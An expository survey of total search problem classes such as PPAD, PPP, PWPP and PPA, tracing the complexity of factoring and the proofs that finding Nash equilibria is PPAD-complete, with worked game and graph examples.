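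A separate path goes directly from 010 to 111, while 001 and 100 point to each other in a cycle, which has no ends. The valid answers are therefore 110, 111 and 010. Together with the given start 000, the graph has four ends, an even number. Checking an answer takes only a few evaluations of the circuits, no matter how long the path to it is.

With 300 bits the circuits may still be small, but there are about 2 × 10^90 strings, and a path can pass through most of them. A computer taking 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10^36 steps. Composing two copies of S gives a circuit that jumps two steps at a time, but jumping 2^k steps this way takes 2^k copies. Guessing does not help either, since the graph may have only two ends. A faster algorithm would have to exploit the internal structure of the circuits.

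As with PLS, it is essential that any valid answer is accepted. Papadimitriou proved that finding the end of the particular path that starts at 00…0 is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Any such computation can run on a reversible machine, where each state has at most one successor and at most one predecessor. The states are then vertices, the steps are edges, and the path from the initial state ends at the final state, which contains the result. End-of-Line also accepts the graph's other ends, such as final states with a wrong result that no run from the initial state reaches. In *The Computational Complexity of finding Game-Theoretic Solutions*, Savani warns against confusing End-of-Line with "Other end of this line".

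The earliest natural complete problem for PPAD comes from Sperner's lemma, which guarantees that certain coloured subdivisions of a large triangle contain a small triangle with corners of three different colours. In 1994 Papadimitriou proved that the three-dimensional version, with tetrahedra and four colours, is PPAD-complete. He could not settle the two-dimensional version because the paths in his construction would cross. Chen and Deng proved it PPAD-complete in 2006.

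PPADS differs from PPAD only in that a solution must be a vertex where a path stops. In the three-bit example, 110 and 111 remain valid and 010 does not. Papadimitriou equated the two classes by mistake in a preliminary version of his paper. In the final version he left open whether they are equal, and remarked that the stricter class seemed to add no natural problems of interest. Beame, Cook and colleagues later named a natural complete problem for PPADS in *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (1997). The problem is Sperner's problem in three or more dimensions, restricted to solutions in which the colours appear in one of the two possible orientations.

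### Pigeonholes: PPP and PWPP

The canonical problem for PPP has a single circuit C with n input bits and n output bits. The task is to find either an input that C maps to 00…0 or two different inputs with the same output. If C maps no input to 00…0, the 2^n inputs have at most 2^n − 1 possible outputs, so two of them must have the same output.

In Equal Sums, Papadimitriou's example of a natural problem in PPP, the input is n positive whole numbers with a sum below 2^n − 1, and the task is to find two different subsets with the same sum. Four numbers have 16 subsets, counting the empty one. If the numbers add up to at most 14, there are only 15 possible sums, so two subsets must have the same sum. For 1, 2, 4 and 7, the subsets {7} and {1, 2, 4} both add up to 7. Papadimitriou asked whether Equal Sums is complete for PPP.

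Sotiraki, Zampetakis and Zirdelis found natural complete problems about lattices in 2018, according to Ishizuka. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. For example, the multiples of 7 are a lattice in one dimension. Any seven different whole numbers include either a multiple of 7 or two numbers whose difference is a multiple of 7, and Blichfeldt's theorem extends this to more dimensions. A lattice divides the points with whole-number coordinates into a finite number of groups, and two points belong to the same group if their difference lies in the lattice. The input of one of the complete problems is a lattice and a circuit that describes a set of at least as many points as there are groups. The task is to find a point of the set that lies in the lattice, or two points of the set whose difference does.

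A polynomial-time algorithm for the canonical problem of PPP would invert every candidate one-way permutation. A one-way permutation π is fast to compute and maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves, but is hard to invert. To find the y with π(y) = x, we can use a circuit that computes π and then flips each output bit where x has a 1. This circuit has no collisions and outputs 00…0 only on y, so y is the only solution to the canonical problem. Hard instances need NOT gates, because without them, changing input bits from 0 to 1 can only change output bits from 0 to 1. Starting with the input 00…0 and turning on its bits one by one therefore gives n + 1 outputs in which no bit ever returns to 0. Either two of these outputs are equal, which gives a collision, or they are all different and the first must be 00…0.

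*Integer factoring and modular square roots* (Jeřábek, 2012) gave PWPP its name. Its canonical problem is to find two different inputs that produce the same output in a circuit with n + 1 input bits and n output bits. Breaking a cryptographic hash function means solving a problem of this kind, since such functions compress long messages into short strings.

The amount of compression does not matter. A circuit C that turns 301 bits into 300 can also be used to compress 1,000 bits to 300. We apply C to the first 301 bits, append the next input bit to the output, apply C again, and continue until no bits are left. If two different 1,000-bit inputs give the same result, then the inputs to C at the last step where they differ are a collision, because the outputs at that step agree. Ishizuka reports that Hubáček and Václavek proved a general form of the discrete logarithm problem PWPP-complete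 in 2021. This problem asks which power of one given group element equals another, where a circuit supplies the rule for multiplying.

### How the classes fit together

Four inclusions follow from short reductions.

PPAD lies in PPADS because both problems take the same two circuits as input, and every vertex where a path stops is also an answer to End-of-Line. PPAD lies in PPA because, if we ignore the directions of the edges, the ends of the directed paths are exactly the vertices with one edge.

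A construction from Beame and colleagues shows that PPADS lies in PPP. It maps each vertex with an outgoing edge to its successor, each isolated vertex to itself, and each vertex where a path stops to 00…0. Two vertices cannot share a successor, and nothing points to 00…0, so only the vertices where a path stops map to 00…0, and any collision is between two of them. In the three-bit example, 110 and 111 both map to 000, and the construction never finds 010 because no string maps to it.

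PWPP lies in PPP because one can take a circuit from n + 1 bits to n bits and add an output bit that is always 1. The new circuit has as many output bits as input bits and never produces 00…0, so the only solutions are collisions.

PLS rests on a different principle, and no inclusion between PLS and the other five classes is known. PPAD and PLS have many problems in common, which form the class CLS. Proving any of the four inclusions strict would prove P ≠ NP. But Beame and colleagues showed that neither PPA nor PPADS reduces to PPAD, and that PPP does not reduce to PPADS, if the reductions can evaluate the circuits but not inspect them.

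### Where factoring belongs

Papadimitriou ended his paper with open questions, including whether factoring belongs to any of these classes. Buresh-Oppenheim gave a partial answer for numbers of a special form. Jeřábek then showed that factoring any whole number reduces to problems in both PPA and PWPP, if the reduction may make random choices.

Factoring is linked to the pigeonhole principle as follows. Let N be odd, with at least two different prime factors (a computer can recognise and factor even numbers and prime powers directly). Let a and b be random numbers below N that share no factor with it. Each x from 1 to (N − 1)/2 gives three inputs, which map to the remainders of x², ax² and bx² modulo N. There are then 3(N − 1)/2 inputs and at most N outputs, so for all but the smallest N the map compresses enough to give a problem in PWPP.

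If x² and y² leave the same remainder for different x and y, then N divides (x − y)(x + y). Both factors are nonzero and smaller than N in absolute value, so x − y shares a proper divisor with N. For N = 15, the numbers 1 and 4 collide because their squares, 1 and 16, leave the same remainder, and 4 − 1 = 3 divides 15. A collision between x² and ay² gives either a divisor of N or a square root of a modulo N, and the other mixed collisions give a divisor or a square root of b or of ab. With probability at least 3/8, none of a, b and ab has a square root modulo N, and then every collision gives a divisor. If the attempt fails, one tries again with new values of a and b.

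Michael Rabin's older reduction from factoring to computing square roots modulo N does not work for search classes. Rabin picks a random x, asks for a square root of x², and has an even chance of getting one other than x and −x, which reveals a divisor of N. But a reduction between total search problems must succeed for every valid solution, including x itself.

The proof for PPA is longer. Jeřábek uses the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute and equals 1 for every number that has a square root modulo N and shares no factor with N. It can also equal 1 for a number with no square root. For N = 8,051 = 83 × 97, the symbol of 5 is 1, but 5 has no square root modulo 83 or 97, so it has none modulo N. The intermediate problem is to take a number with symbol 1 and find either its square root modulo N or a divisor of N other than 1 and N. For 5 and 8,051, the only valid answers are 83 and 97.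 Jeřábek proved that this problem is in PPA by deriving the rules for computing the symbol from the parity principle.

The random choices are unnecessary if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, because it guarantees suitable numbers below 2(ln N)². The hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of certain functions in number theory. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a computer check of the whole proof finished without errors. The proof and Jeřábek's theorem together place factoring in both PPA and PWPP without any assumption. Jeřábek left open whether factoring reduces to PPAD. If it did, a fast algorithm for End-of-Line would break RSA encryption.

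### Repeated calls and hierarchies

The reductions that define these classes translate an input into a single instance of the canonical problem. A more general kind of reduction solves several instances, each of which can depend on the answers to earlier ones. Buss and Johnson (2012), in *Propositional Proofs and Reductions between NP Search Problems*, observed that this adds no power for PPA, PPAD, PPADS and PLS, because a single instance can always replace the series.

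For PPAD, suppose an algorithm finds an end y of one graph and then needs an end of a second graph that depends on y. The two searches can be combined into one graph. Each y where a path of the first graph stops gets an edge to the starting vertex of a copy of its second graph. Each y where an extra path starts gets an edge from the original starting vertex of a copy whose edges are all reversed. The given start is then the only vertex of the first graph that is still an end. Every other end lies in one of the copies, and its name contains the answers to both searches.

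Nobody has found a similar construction for PPP. Fleming, Grosser, Pitassi and Robere proved in 2024 that none exists if the reduction can only evaluate the circuits.

*Hierarchies Within TFNP* (Ghentiyala and Li, 2025) defines classes whose circuits can themselves solve canonical problems. PPP^PPA, for example, has the canonical problem of PPP, but the circuit may contain gates that solve problems in PPA. Such circuits can describe objects that seem to need this help, such as a function whose value depends on the factors of its input.

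The definition has to account for search problems with several solutions. For example, a gate that returns a proper divisor of its input may return 2 or 8 for 32. If it returned 2 while the circuit processed one string and 8 while it processed another, the two strings might appear to collide even though no consistent choice of answers makes them collide. Ghentiyala and Li therefore require a solution to list the answers of all the gates used in checking it, and repeated questions must get the same answer. This keeps the new classes inside TFNP.

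Ghentiyala and Li proved that PPA^PPA = PPA and PLS^PLS = PLS, so adding gates for a class's own problems to its circuits does not enlarge either class. The same holds for a class called LOSSY. Its problem gives one circuit that compresses strings and another that expands them, and asks for a string that changes when compressed and then expanded. Since factoring is in PPA, a reduction to PPA can now use circuits with factoring gates. Ghentiyala and Li also showed that finding a large prime without random choices, a problem that had long resisted classification, is in PPP^PPP. This proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis too.

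They left open whether PPAD^PPAD = PPAD, and likewise for PPADS. The attached copies used for repeated calls do not settle this, because an algorithm makes only polynomially many calls. Here the successor and predecessor circuits may call an End-of-Line gate at every vertex of an exponentially large graph, and all the answers must agree. Ghentiyala and Li enforced this agreement for PPA, PLS and LOSSY in three different ways, each relying on a special feature of the class.

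## By 1994: finding a Nash equilibrium is placed in PPAD

Path-following methods for finding equilibria are older than PPAD, and Savani gives two as the motivation for the class. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from 1964, finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. For more players, a path through a finely divided space of mixed strategies leads to an ε-Nash equilibrium. To reduce either search to End-of-Line, which asks for another end of a path in a huge directed graph, every stop on the path needs a short name, a fast procedure must find the next and previous stops, and every end except the start must give an equilibrium.

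### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, runs the algorithm on a game in which Alice has actions 1, 2 and 3 and Bob has actions 4 and 5. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: 4 | Bob: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Alice: 2** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Alice: 3** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Each of Alice's mixed strategies has a label for every action of hers that it does not use and for every action of Bob's that is a best response to it. Bob's strategies get their labels in the same way. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when together they have all five labels, because a missing label means that some player uses an action that is not a best response.

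The vertices are Alice's few strategies with three labels, Bob's few strategies with two, and an all-zero point for each player. The all-zero points are not strategies, but the algorithm can start from them.

| Alice's vertex | Labels | Bob's vertex | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0) | 1, 5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1, 2 |
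| (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2, 3 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1) | 3, 4 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | | |

For example, (0, 3/5, 2/5) has label 1 because Alice does not use action 1, and labels 4 and 5 because both of Bob's actions earn him 12/5 against it.

A pivot drops one label from a vertex and picks up a new one by moving to the only neighbouring vertex that has all the other labels. The algorithm starts at the two all-zero points, which together have all five labels, and chooses one label that may go missing, here label 2.

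| Step | Pivot | New vertex | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice drops 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | Bob drops 5 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| 3 | Alice drops 3 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 4 |
| 4 | Bob drops 4 | (1/3, 2/3) | 2 |

In each of the first three pivots, one player picks up a label that the other already has, so the other can drop it. In the fourth, a player picks up label 2, so no label is missing and the pair is an equilibrium.

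The steps also make sense in terms of the game. When Alice plays action 2, Bob's best response is 5, and her best response to 5 is 3. She moves probability from 2 to 3 until action 4 earns Bob as much as 5 does. Bob then moves probability from 5 to 4 until action 2 earns Alice as much as 3 does.

The path cannot return to its start or run into itself. Any position where label 2 is missing has exactly one duplicate label. Either player can drop it, so the position has exactly two neighbours, and the algorithm arrives from one and moves to the other. A position with all the labels has only one neighbour, reached by dropping label 2. Returning to the start would require a second neighbour there, and returning to a later position would require a third. Since there are finitely many positions, the path must end at another position with all the labels.

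The same argument shows that the number of equilibria is odd, because the paths join the equilibria and the all-zero start in pairs, and the start is not an equilibrium. In this game, the path that begins at the pure equilibrium (1, 0, 0), (1, 0) takes two pivots to reach the third equilibrium, (2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3). A different missing label can lead from the start to a different equilibrium, and in this game label 1 leads to the pure one. Trying every label does not always find all the equilibria, however. Robert Wilson constructed a game with three actions per player in which every missing label leads to the same equilibrium, and paths from the start never reach two others.

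All of this assumes that no strategy has more best responses than it has actions in use, since otherwise a vertex could have too many labels. Deciding whether a game satisfies this condition is hard (coNP-complete), so the algorithm cannot simply check it first. Instead, it breaks ties by a consistent rule, which makes the pivots work in every two-player game.

### Which way is forward

This alone would place the problem in PPA, where graphs are undirected. PPAD also requires a fast procedure that can tell the next position on the path from the previous one, given only the current position. Lloyd Shapley found a way to do this in 1974, and Michael Todd developed it for pivots in 1976.

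We can rescale every strategy so that the other player's best payoff against it is 1. Alice's strategies then satisfy five inequalities: x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1. Bob's satisfy five similar ones. Each label belongs to two of the ten inequalities, one for an unused action and one for a best response, and a strategy has the label if it makes either one an equality. At every position, exactly five of the ten inequalities are equalities.

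The coefficients of these five inequalities form the columns of a 5 × 5 matrix, arranged by label, with x₁ ≥ 0 written as −x₁ ≤ 0. At a position where label 2 is missing, another label has two inequalities, so one of them goes into column 2. Swapping the two inequalities swaps two columns, which changes the sign of the determinant. The rule is to drop the inequality that makes the determinant negative when it is in column 2. If the two players have an even number of actions in total, the rule is to drop the one that makes it positive.

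After step 1, for example, label 5 occurs twice, because Bob does not use action 5 and because action 5 is his best response to Alice's strategy. The determinant is −4 with the first of these inequalities in column 2 and 4 with the second. Under the rule, Bob can therefore drop label 5, as in step 2, while dropping Alice's copy would lead back to the start.

The rule never reverses along a path. A pivot replaces the dropped inequality's column with the new one's, and von Stengel proves that this always changes the sign of the determinant. So the algorithm arrives with a positive determinant and the new inequality in column 2. Swapping the two candidates makes the determinant negative again, so the next move is to drop the older copy.

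Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, write out the resulting successor and predecessor circuits. A position's name has one bit per inequality, showing whether that inequality holds with equality. Flipping a fixed set of bits turns the start's name into 00…0. To find a neighbour, the circuits solve linear equations and compute determinants, which takes polynomial time because all the numbers are short. The circuits map any string that does not name a position to itself.

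For the example game, the End-of-Line graph has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vertices, of which only eight lie on paths. Five are on the path in the table, and three are on a path from (2/3, 1/3, 0), (2/3, 1/3) to the pure equilibrium. Apart from the given start, the ends of these paths are the game's three equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues credit Papadimitriou's 1994 paper with placing the two-player problem in PPAD.

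The determinant also gives each equilibrium a sign, called its index, which is +1 where a path stops and −1 where one starts. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is PPADS-complete for two-player games that satisfy the condition on best responses. The input to this problem is just two payoff matrices, while earlier PPADS-complete problems had a circuit or a Turing machine in the input. Game theorists are also interested in equilibria of index +1 because these are the ones that can be made a game's only equilibrium by adding suitable actions that are not best responses to it.

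### Long paths

The Lemke–Howson algorithm tends to be fast in practice, but it does not always run in polynomial time. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games with d actions per player on which the number of steps grows exponentially with d, whichever label the algorithm drops first. It also extends the construction to games where the players have different numbers of actions. On these games, searching for an equilibrium by trying possible sets of actions that the players use with positive probability also takes exponential time on average.

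A long path would not matter if there were a shortcut to its end. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding any one of the equilibria the Lemke-Howson algorithm can reach from its start is PSPACE-complete. They reduced from the problem of finding the end of the particular path that begins at 00…0, which is also PSPACE-complete. Because the algorithm may begin with any label, they put two copies of a game that encodes this path into a larger game. The missing label belongs to at most one copy, and the equilibrium restricted to the other copy gives the end of the path.

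They obtained the same result for the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which selects one equilibrium when a game has several. The players begin with a simple game G₀ whose solution is obvious. The payoffs then change gradually according to (1 − t)G₀ + tG, reaching those of the intended game G at t = 1. The procedure follows a continuous path from the solution of G₀ and selects the equilibrium at its end. Finding this equilibrium is PSPACE-complete even for two players, and t can reverse direction exponentially many times along the path.

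None of this conflicts with membership in PPAD, because End-of-Line accepts any end.

### More players: colouring a triangle

With three or more players, the payoffs contain products of the other players' probabilities, so the conditions for a best response are no longer linear. The proof for this case uses Nash's rule, which raises the probabilities of actions that would earn a player more than their current strategy. The fixed points of this rule are the equilibria. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and a lemma Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 gives a way to search for one.

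Sperner's lemma concerns a large triangle divided into small triangles. The large triangle's corners have three different colours, and every point on a side has the colour of one of that side's two ends. Points inside may have any of the three colours. The lemma guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. If both players use the same mixed strategy, Nash's rule changes both strategies in the same way, so one triangle is enough to show them. The grid below contains all strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/4. The top corner is pure scissors, the bottom left is pure rock, and the bottom right is pure paper. Each point has the colour of the action, among those played with positive probability, whose probability falls most under Nash's rule.

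```
            S
          S   S
        S   S   P
      R   R   P   P
    R   R   R   P   P
```

The second point in the fourth row gives rock probability 1/2 and paper and scissors 1/4 each. Paper would earn 5/8 against this strategy, 1/8 more than the average of 1/2, and the other two actions have no gain. Nash's rule changes the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors to 4/9, 1/3 and 2/9. Rock falls by 1/18 and scissors by 1/36, so the colour is R.

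Such a colouring always satisfies the conditions of the lemma. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the rule is applied, so the probability of at least one action in use does not rise. A corner uses only one action, so it gets that action's colour. A point on a side uses only the actions at the side's two ends, so it gets one of their two colours.

We can find the three-coloured triangle by treating every small triangle as a room and every edge between an R and a P as a door. The bottom side begins with R and ends with P, so it has an odd number of doors, and the other two sides have none. In this example, the only outside door is between the third and fourth points of the bottom row. It leads into a room whose third corner is P. That room's other door, on its left side, leads into a room whose third corner is R. The other door of that room opens upwards into a room whose third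 corner is S. This last room has all three colours, and the exact equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is at its centre.

The walk never involves a choice, because a room with corners R and P has exactly one other door unless its third corner is S. It also cannot enter a room twice, since that room would need a third door. The walk could leave through the bottom side if that side had several doors, so Papadimitriou adds a strip of triangles below it that leaves only one door to the outside.

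This path has a direction too. Going forward, one always has R on the left and P on the right, so the colours of a single room show which of its doors is the way out. There may be other three-coloured rooms that the walk from outside does not reach. Each is either the end of a path or, if its colours are in the opposite order around the triangle, the start of one.

### From three colours to an equilibrium

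Under Nash's rule, the probability of rock does not rise at one corner of a three-coloured triangle, that of paper does not rise at another, and that of scissors does not rise at the third. The corners are close together and the rule is continuous, so no probability rises by more than a small amount anywhere in the triangle. The three changes add up to 0, so no probability falls by much either, and every point of the triangle is nearly fixed. As the grid becomes finer, a sequence of such triangles converges to an exact fixed point. The same method proves Brouwer's theorem.

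A nearly fixed point is an ε-Nash equilibrium for a small ε. In the example, each corner of the three-coloured triangle allows a gain of 1/8. With 2²⁰ steps along each side instead of four, the corners of the triangle around the equilibrium allow a gain of only 2⁻²¹.

Daskalakis and colleagues give the full proof for any fixed number of players. Each player's mixed strategies form a simplex, a generalisation of the triangle to any number of actions, and the grid covers all combinations of strategies. A colour now consists of a player and one of that player's actions. Each grid point gets the colour of the action in use whose probability falls most, across all players. The path, which Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman devised for an earlier algorithm, starts where every player plays their first action and ends at a cell whose corner colours include every action of some one player.

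Such a cell is nearly fixed for all players. By the argument for the triangle, that player's probabilities barely change. The colours also imply that, up to a small error, no other player's probability falls by more than that player's do, so none can rise by much.

### Why the grid may be exponentially fine

The reduction computes the colours of grid points as needed instead of storing them all. For rock-paper-scissors, a grid with 2²⁰ steps per side has about 5 × 10¹¹ points. With 2¹⁰⁰ steps it has about 8 × 10⁵⁹, and no computer could store their colours. Two probabilities determine a point, so specifying one takes only 42 bits in the smaller grid and 202 bits in the larger. To find a point's colour, the successor circuit computes the expected payoffs from the payoff table and applies Nash's rule once.

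For more players, the same idea needs an estimate of how fine the grid must be. With three players, ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, Daskalakis and colleagues show that changing each probability by at most δ changes the result of Nash's rule by at most 661δ. Their formula then gives a grid with about 2.6 × 10⁸/ε² steps. The ε is squared because a player may still be able to gain an amount of order √η by changing strategy at a point that the rule moves by at most η.

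For ε = 2⁻²⁰ this is nearly 2⁶⁸ steps, so each probability takes 68 bits and a grid point takes 2,040. A cell's name consists of one corner and the order of the small shifts of probability, from one action to the next, that lead from that corner to the others. Listing these shifts, of which there are at most 27, takes another 135 bits. The grid has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ points, but halving ε adds only two bits per probability. The problem therefore belongs to PPAD even if the input gives ε in binary.

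### What membership leaves open

These reductions show that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game, or an ε-Nash equilibrium of a game with any fixed number of players, is no harder than End-of-Line. They do not show that either problem is hard, because PPAD also contains every total search problem that can be solved in polynomial time. A reduction from such a problem can solve it directly and ignore the answer to End-of-Line. One example is finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, which can be done by linear programming.

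The exponentially long paths do not prove hardness either, since they show only that one algorithm can be slow. Papadimitriou also mentions a theorem that any algorithm for finding Brouwer fixed points needs exponentially many steps in the worst case if it can only evaluate the function. But that theorem covers arbitrary continuous functions, and the functions that come from games might be easier.

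*Topics in Multiagent Learning* (Daskalakis, 2023) describes membership in PPAD as a "partial success" and judges the class by whether the problems that motivated it are complete for it. By 1994, finding Nash equilibria had been reduced to finding Brouwer fixed points, which had been reduced to Sperner's lemma, which had been reduced to End-of-Line. Papadimitriou had reversed the last two reductions by proving the Brouwer and Sperner problems PPAD-complete, but a reduction from Brouwer fixed points to games was still missing. In 2001 Papadimitriou still ranked the complexity of finding an equilibrium, together with factoring, as "the most important concrete open question on the boundary of P today".

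## 2005 to 2009: the proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete

In September 2005 Daskalakis and colleagues posted the missing reduction from Brouwer fixed points to games, proving that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to three players, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou did so independently with a different proof.

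A few months after the four-player proof, Chen and Deng proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well. Many researchers had expected two players to be easier, because two-player games always have equilibria with rational probabilities. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, also give a historical reason. For zero-sum games, John von Neumann proved that equilibria exist, and George Dantzig's simplex algorithm found them in finitely many steps. Later work showed that this algorithm can take exponential time, and in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid algorithm solved the problem in polynomial time. Research on general two-player games had followed the same path through Nash's theorem, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, and Savani and von Stengel's construction of games on which that algorithm takes exponentially many steps. A polynomial-time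 algorithm seemed to be next, and researchers had conjectured in several papers that one exists.

### A path through a cube

The four-player proof starts from End-of-Line, the search for another end of a path in a huge directed graph. Daskalakis and colleagues draw this graph inside a cube. For a graph with n-bit vertex names, they divide each side of the cube into 2^(n+4) parts and give each of the resulting small cubes one of four colours. Each colour stands for a direction in which a function moves points by a tiny distance α.

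| Colour | Movement |
|---|---|
| 1 | x grows by α |
| 2 | y grows by α |
| 3 | z grows by α |
| 0 | x, y and z all shrink by α |

The function moves the centre of every small cube in this way and interpolates between the centres. Equal amounts of all four movements cancel, but no mixture of three or fewer does. A fixed point must therefore lie near a point where all four colours meet, and the search problem is to find such a point. The faces x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0 have colours 1, 2 and 3, and the opposite faces have colour 0, so the function moves points on the surface of the whole cube inwards.

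Most of the interior has colour 0. The paths of the End-of-Line graph become thin tubes with colours 1, 2 and 3, each built around a line. With n = 3, for example, there are 128 small cubes along each side. If the graph has an edge from vertex 5 to vertex 6, the line runs straight from each of these points to the next, measured in small cubes:

(42, 3, 3), (46, 3, 3), (46, 46, 3), (46, 46, 125), (3, 46, 125), (3, 50, 125), (50, 50, 125), (50, 50, 3), (50, 3, 3).

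The line runs from vertex 5's place near the bottom edge of the cube to vertex 6's place on the same edge. All long stretches run in the y direction near the bottom of the cube and in the x direction near the top. Vertical shafts connect the two levels, so lines never cross.

Four small cubes surround each stretch of the line, one of colour 1, one of colour 2 and two of colour 3, forming a tube. Colour 0 touches all three other colours at one point only at the tip of a line, where a path of the graph begins or ends. The tube from the given start 00…0 is an exception. It begins in the corner of the whole cube where the faces of colours 1, 2 and 3 meet, so colour 0 cannot reach that end. The points where all four colours meet therefore correspond exactly to the solutions of End-of-Line.

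The tube must not twist, because a twist would also bring all four colours together. Between one vertex's place and the next, the two cubes of colour 3 move from below the line to above it, or the reverse. The construction therefore first duplicates vertices so that every edge joins an even-numbered vertex to an odd-numbered one, and then uses opposite arrangements for even and odd vertices. A circuit can compute the colour of any small cube from its position with a few evaluations of the graph's successor and predecessor circuits.

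### Games that calculate

The next step is to build a game whose equilibria correspond to fixed points of this function. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number between 0 and 1. Three players represent the coordinates x, y and z of a point. The other players' payoffs force their probabilities to follow from these coordinates, like the values in a circuit. The game is graphical, so its description is short even with thousands of players.

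Here is the gate that multiplies a number by a constant α between 0 and 1. Player v represents the input, player u represents the output, and w is a helper. Write p(v) for the probability that v plays 1, and p(u) likewise. Player u earns 1 for choosing a different action from w:

| Payoff to u | w plays 0 | w plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **u plays 0** | 0 | 1 |
| **u plays 1** | 1 | 0 |

The helper's payoffs depend on v and u:

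| Action of w | Payoff to w | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α if v plays 1, otherwise 0 | α · p(v) |
| 1 | 1 if u plays 1, otherwise 0 | p(u) |

Every Nash equilibrium has p(u) = α · p(v). If p(u) were larger than α · p(v), w would earn more from action 1 and would always play it. Since u earns more by differing from w, u would then always play 0, so p(u) would be 0 and could not be larger than α · p(v). If p(u) were smaller than α · p(v), w would always play 0 and u would always play 1. Then p(u) would be 1, which is impossible because α · p(v) is at most 1.

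With α = 1/2 and p(v) = 0.6, for example, u plays 1 with probability 0.3. Because u uses both actions, both must give it the same expected payoff, so w plays each of its actions with probability 1/2. The gate does not affect v's payoff, so v can also be the output of another gate, and u can be an input to other gates.

The argument still works for approximate equilibria. If every action that any player uses earns within ε of that player's best one (a well-supported equilibrium), then p(u) differs from α · p(v) by at most ε.

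Other gates differ only in what w earns for playing 0. In the table, a and b are the input players.

| Gate | Payoff to w for action 0 | Value of p(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | α in every case | α |
| Copy | 1 if a plays 1 | p(a) |
| Sum | 1 for each of a and b that plays 1 | p(a) + p(b), but at most 1 |
| Difference | 1 if a plays 1, minus 1 if b plays 1 | p(a) − p(b), but at least 0 |
| Product | 1 if both a and b play 1 | p(a) · p(b) |

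### Comparisons and ties

Comparing p(a) with p(b) takes only one additional player, c. Player c gets a payoff of 1 from action 1 when a plays 1, and from action 0 when b plays 1. If p(a) is larger than p(b), c always plays 1, and if it is smaller, c always plays 0. If the two are equal, both actions have the same expected payoff, so c can play 1 with any probability.

No other gate design removes this weakness. Suppose a gate reliably gave 1 for every input up to 1/2 and 0 for every larger input. We could use a copy gate to feed its output back as its input. In an equilibrium, this value would have to be 1 if it is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is greater. No number satisfies both conditions, so the game would have no equilibrium, which contradicts Nash's theorem.

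The game needs comparisons to convert the coordinates to binary, so that it can simulate the circuit that computes the colours. It compares x with 1/2 to get the first digit, subtracts 1/2 if that digit is 1, compares the remainder with 1/4, and so on. Near a boundary between small cubes, a comparison can give any value between 0 and 1, so the simulated circuit may produce a meaningless movement. Fixed points are always near such boundaries, because they lie where small cubes of different colours meet.

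Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by computing the function at many points of a tiny lattice around (x, y, z) and averaging the results. The lattice is much smaller than one of the small cubes, but its spacing is wider than the zone in which comparisons fail, so at most one lattice value in each coordinate is too close to a boundary. A lattice with 41 values per coordinate has 68,921 points, of which at most 3 × 41² = 5,043, or about 7%, are unreliable.

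Further gates add the average movement to x, y and z and feed the result back to the three coordinate players. In an equilibrium, each coordinate must equal itself plus its average movement, so the average movement is almost zero. Even if 7% of the results are arbitrary, this is possible only if all four colours occur among the reliable points. The small cubes that contain these points share a corner, so all four colours meet there, and this corner identifies an end of a path.

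The movement α is exponentially small, and the errors of the gates must be even smaller. The proof therefore needs an exponentially small ε, which has a short description only in binary.

### From many players to three

The payoff table of a game with thousands of players would be far too large to write down. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore replace the small players with a few large ones. Each large player represents a group of small players, and its action is to choose one small player from the group and an action for that small player. If the large players choose a small player v and all the small players that affect v's payoff, then the large player who represents v earns what v would have earned.

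A large player can choose only one small player at a time, so two small players must be in different groups if one affects the other's payoff, or if both affect the payoff of a third.

A large player might choose only the small players with the most attractive payoffs. To prevent this, the construction adds a high-stakes version of matching pennies. It numbers the small players in each group from 1 to N and arranges the large players in pairs. If both members of a pair choose the same number, one wins M and the other loses M. The potential loser avoids any number that the potential winner favours, and the winner follows the loser, so both spread their choices almost evenly. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that each small player's probability of being chosen differs from 1/N by at most 1/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 1,000,000, that probability is between 0.000999 and 0.001001.

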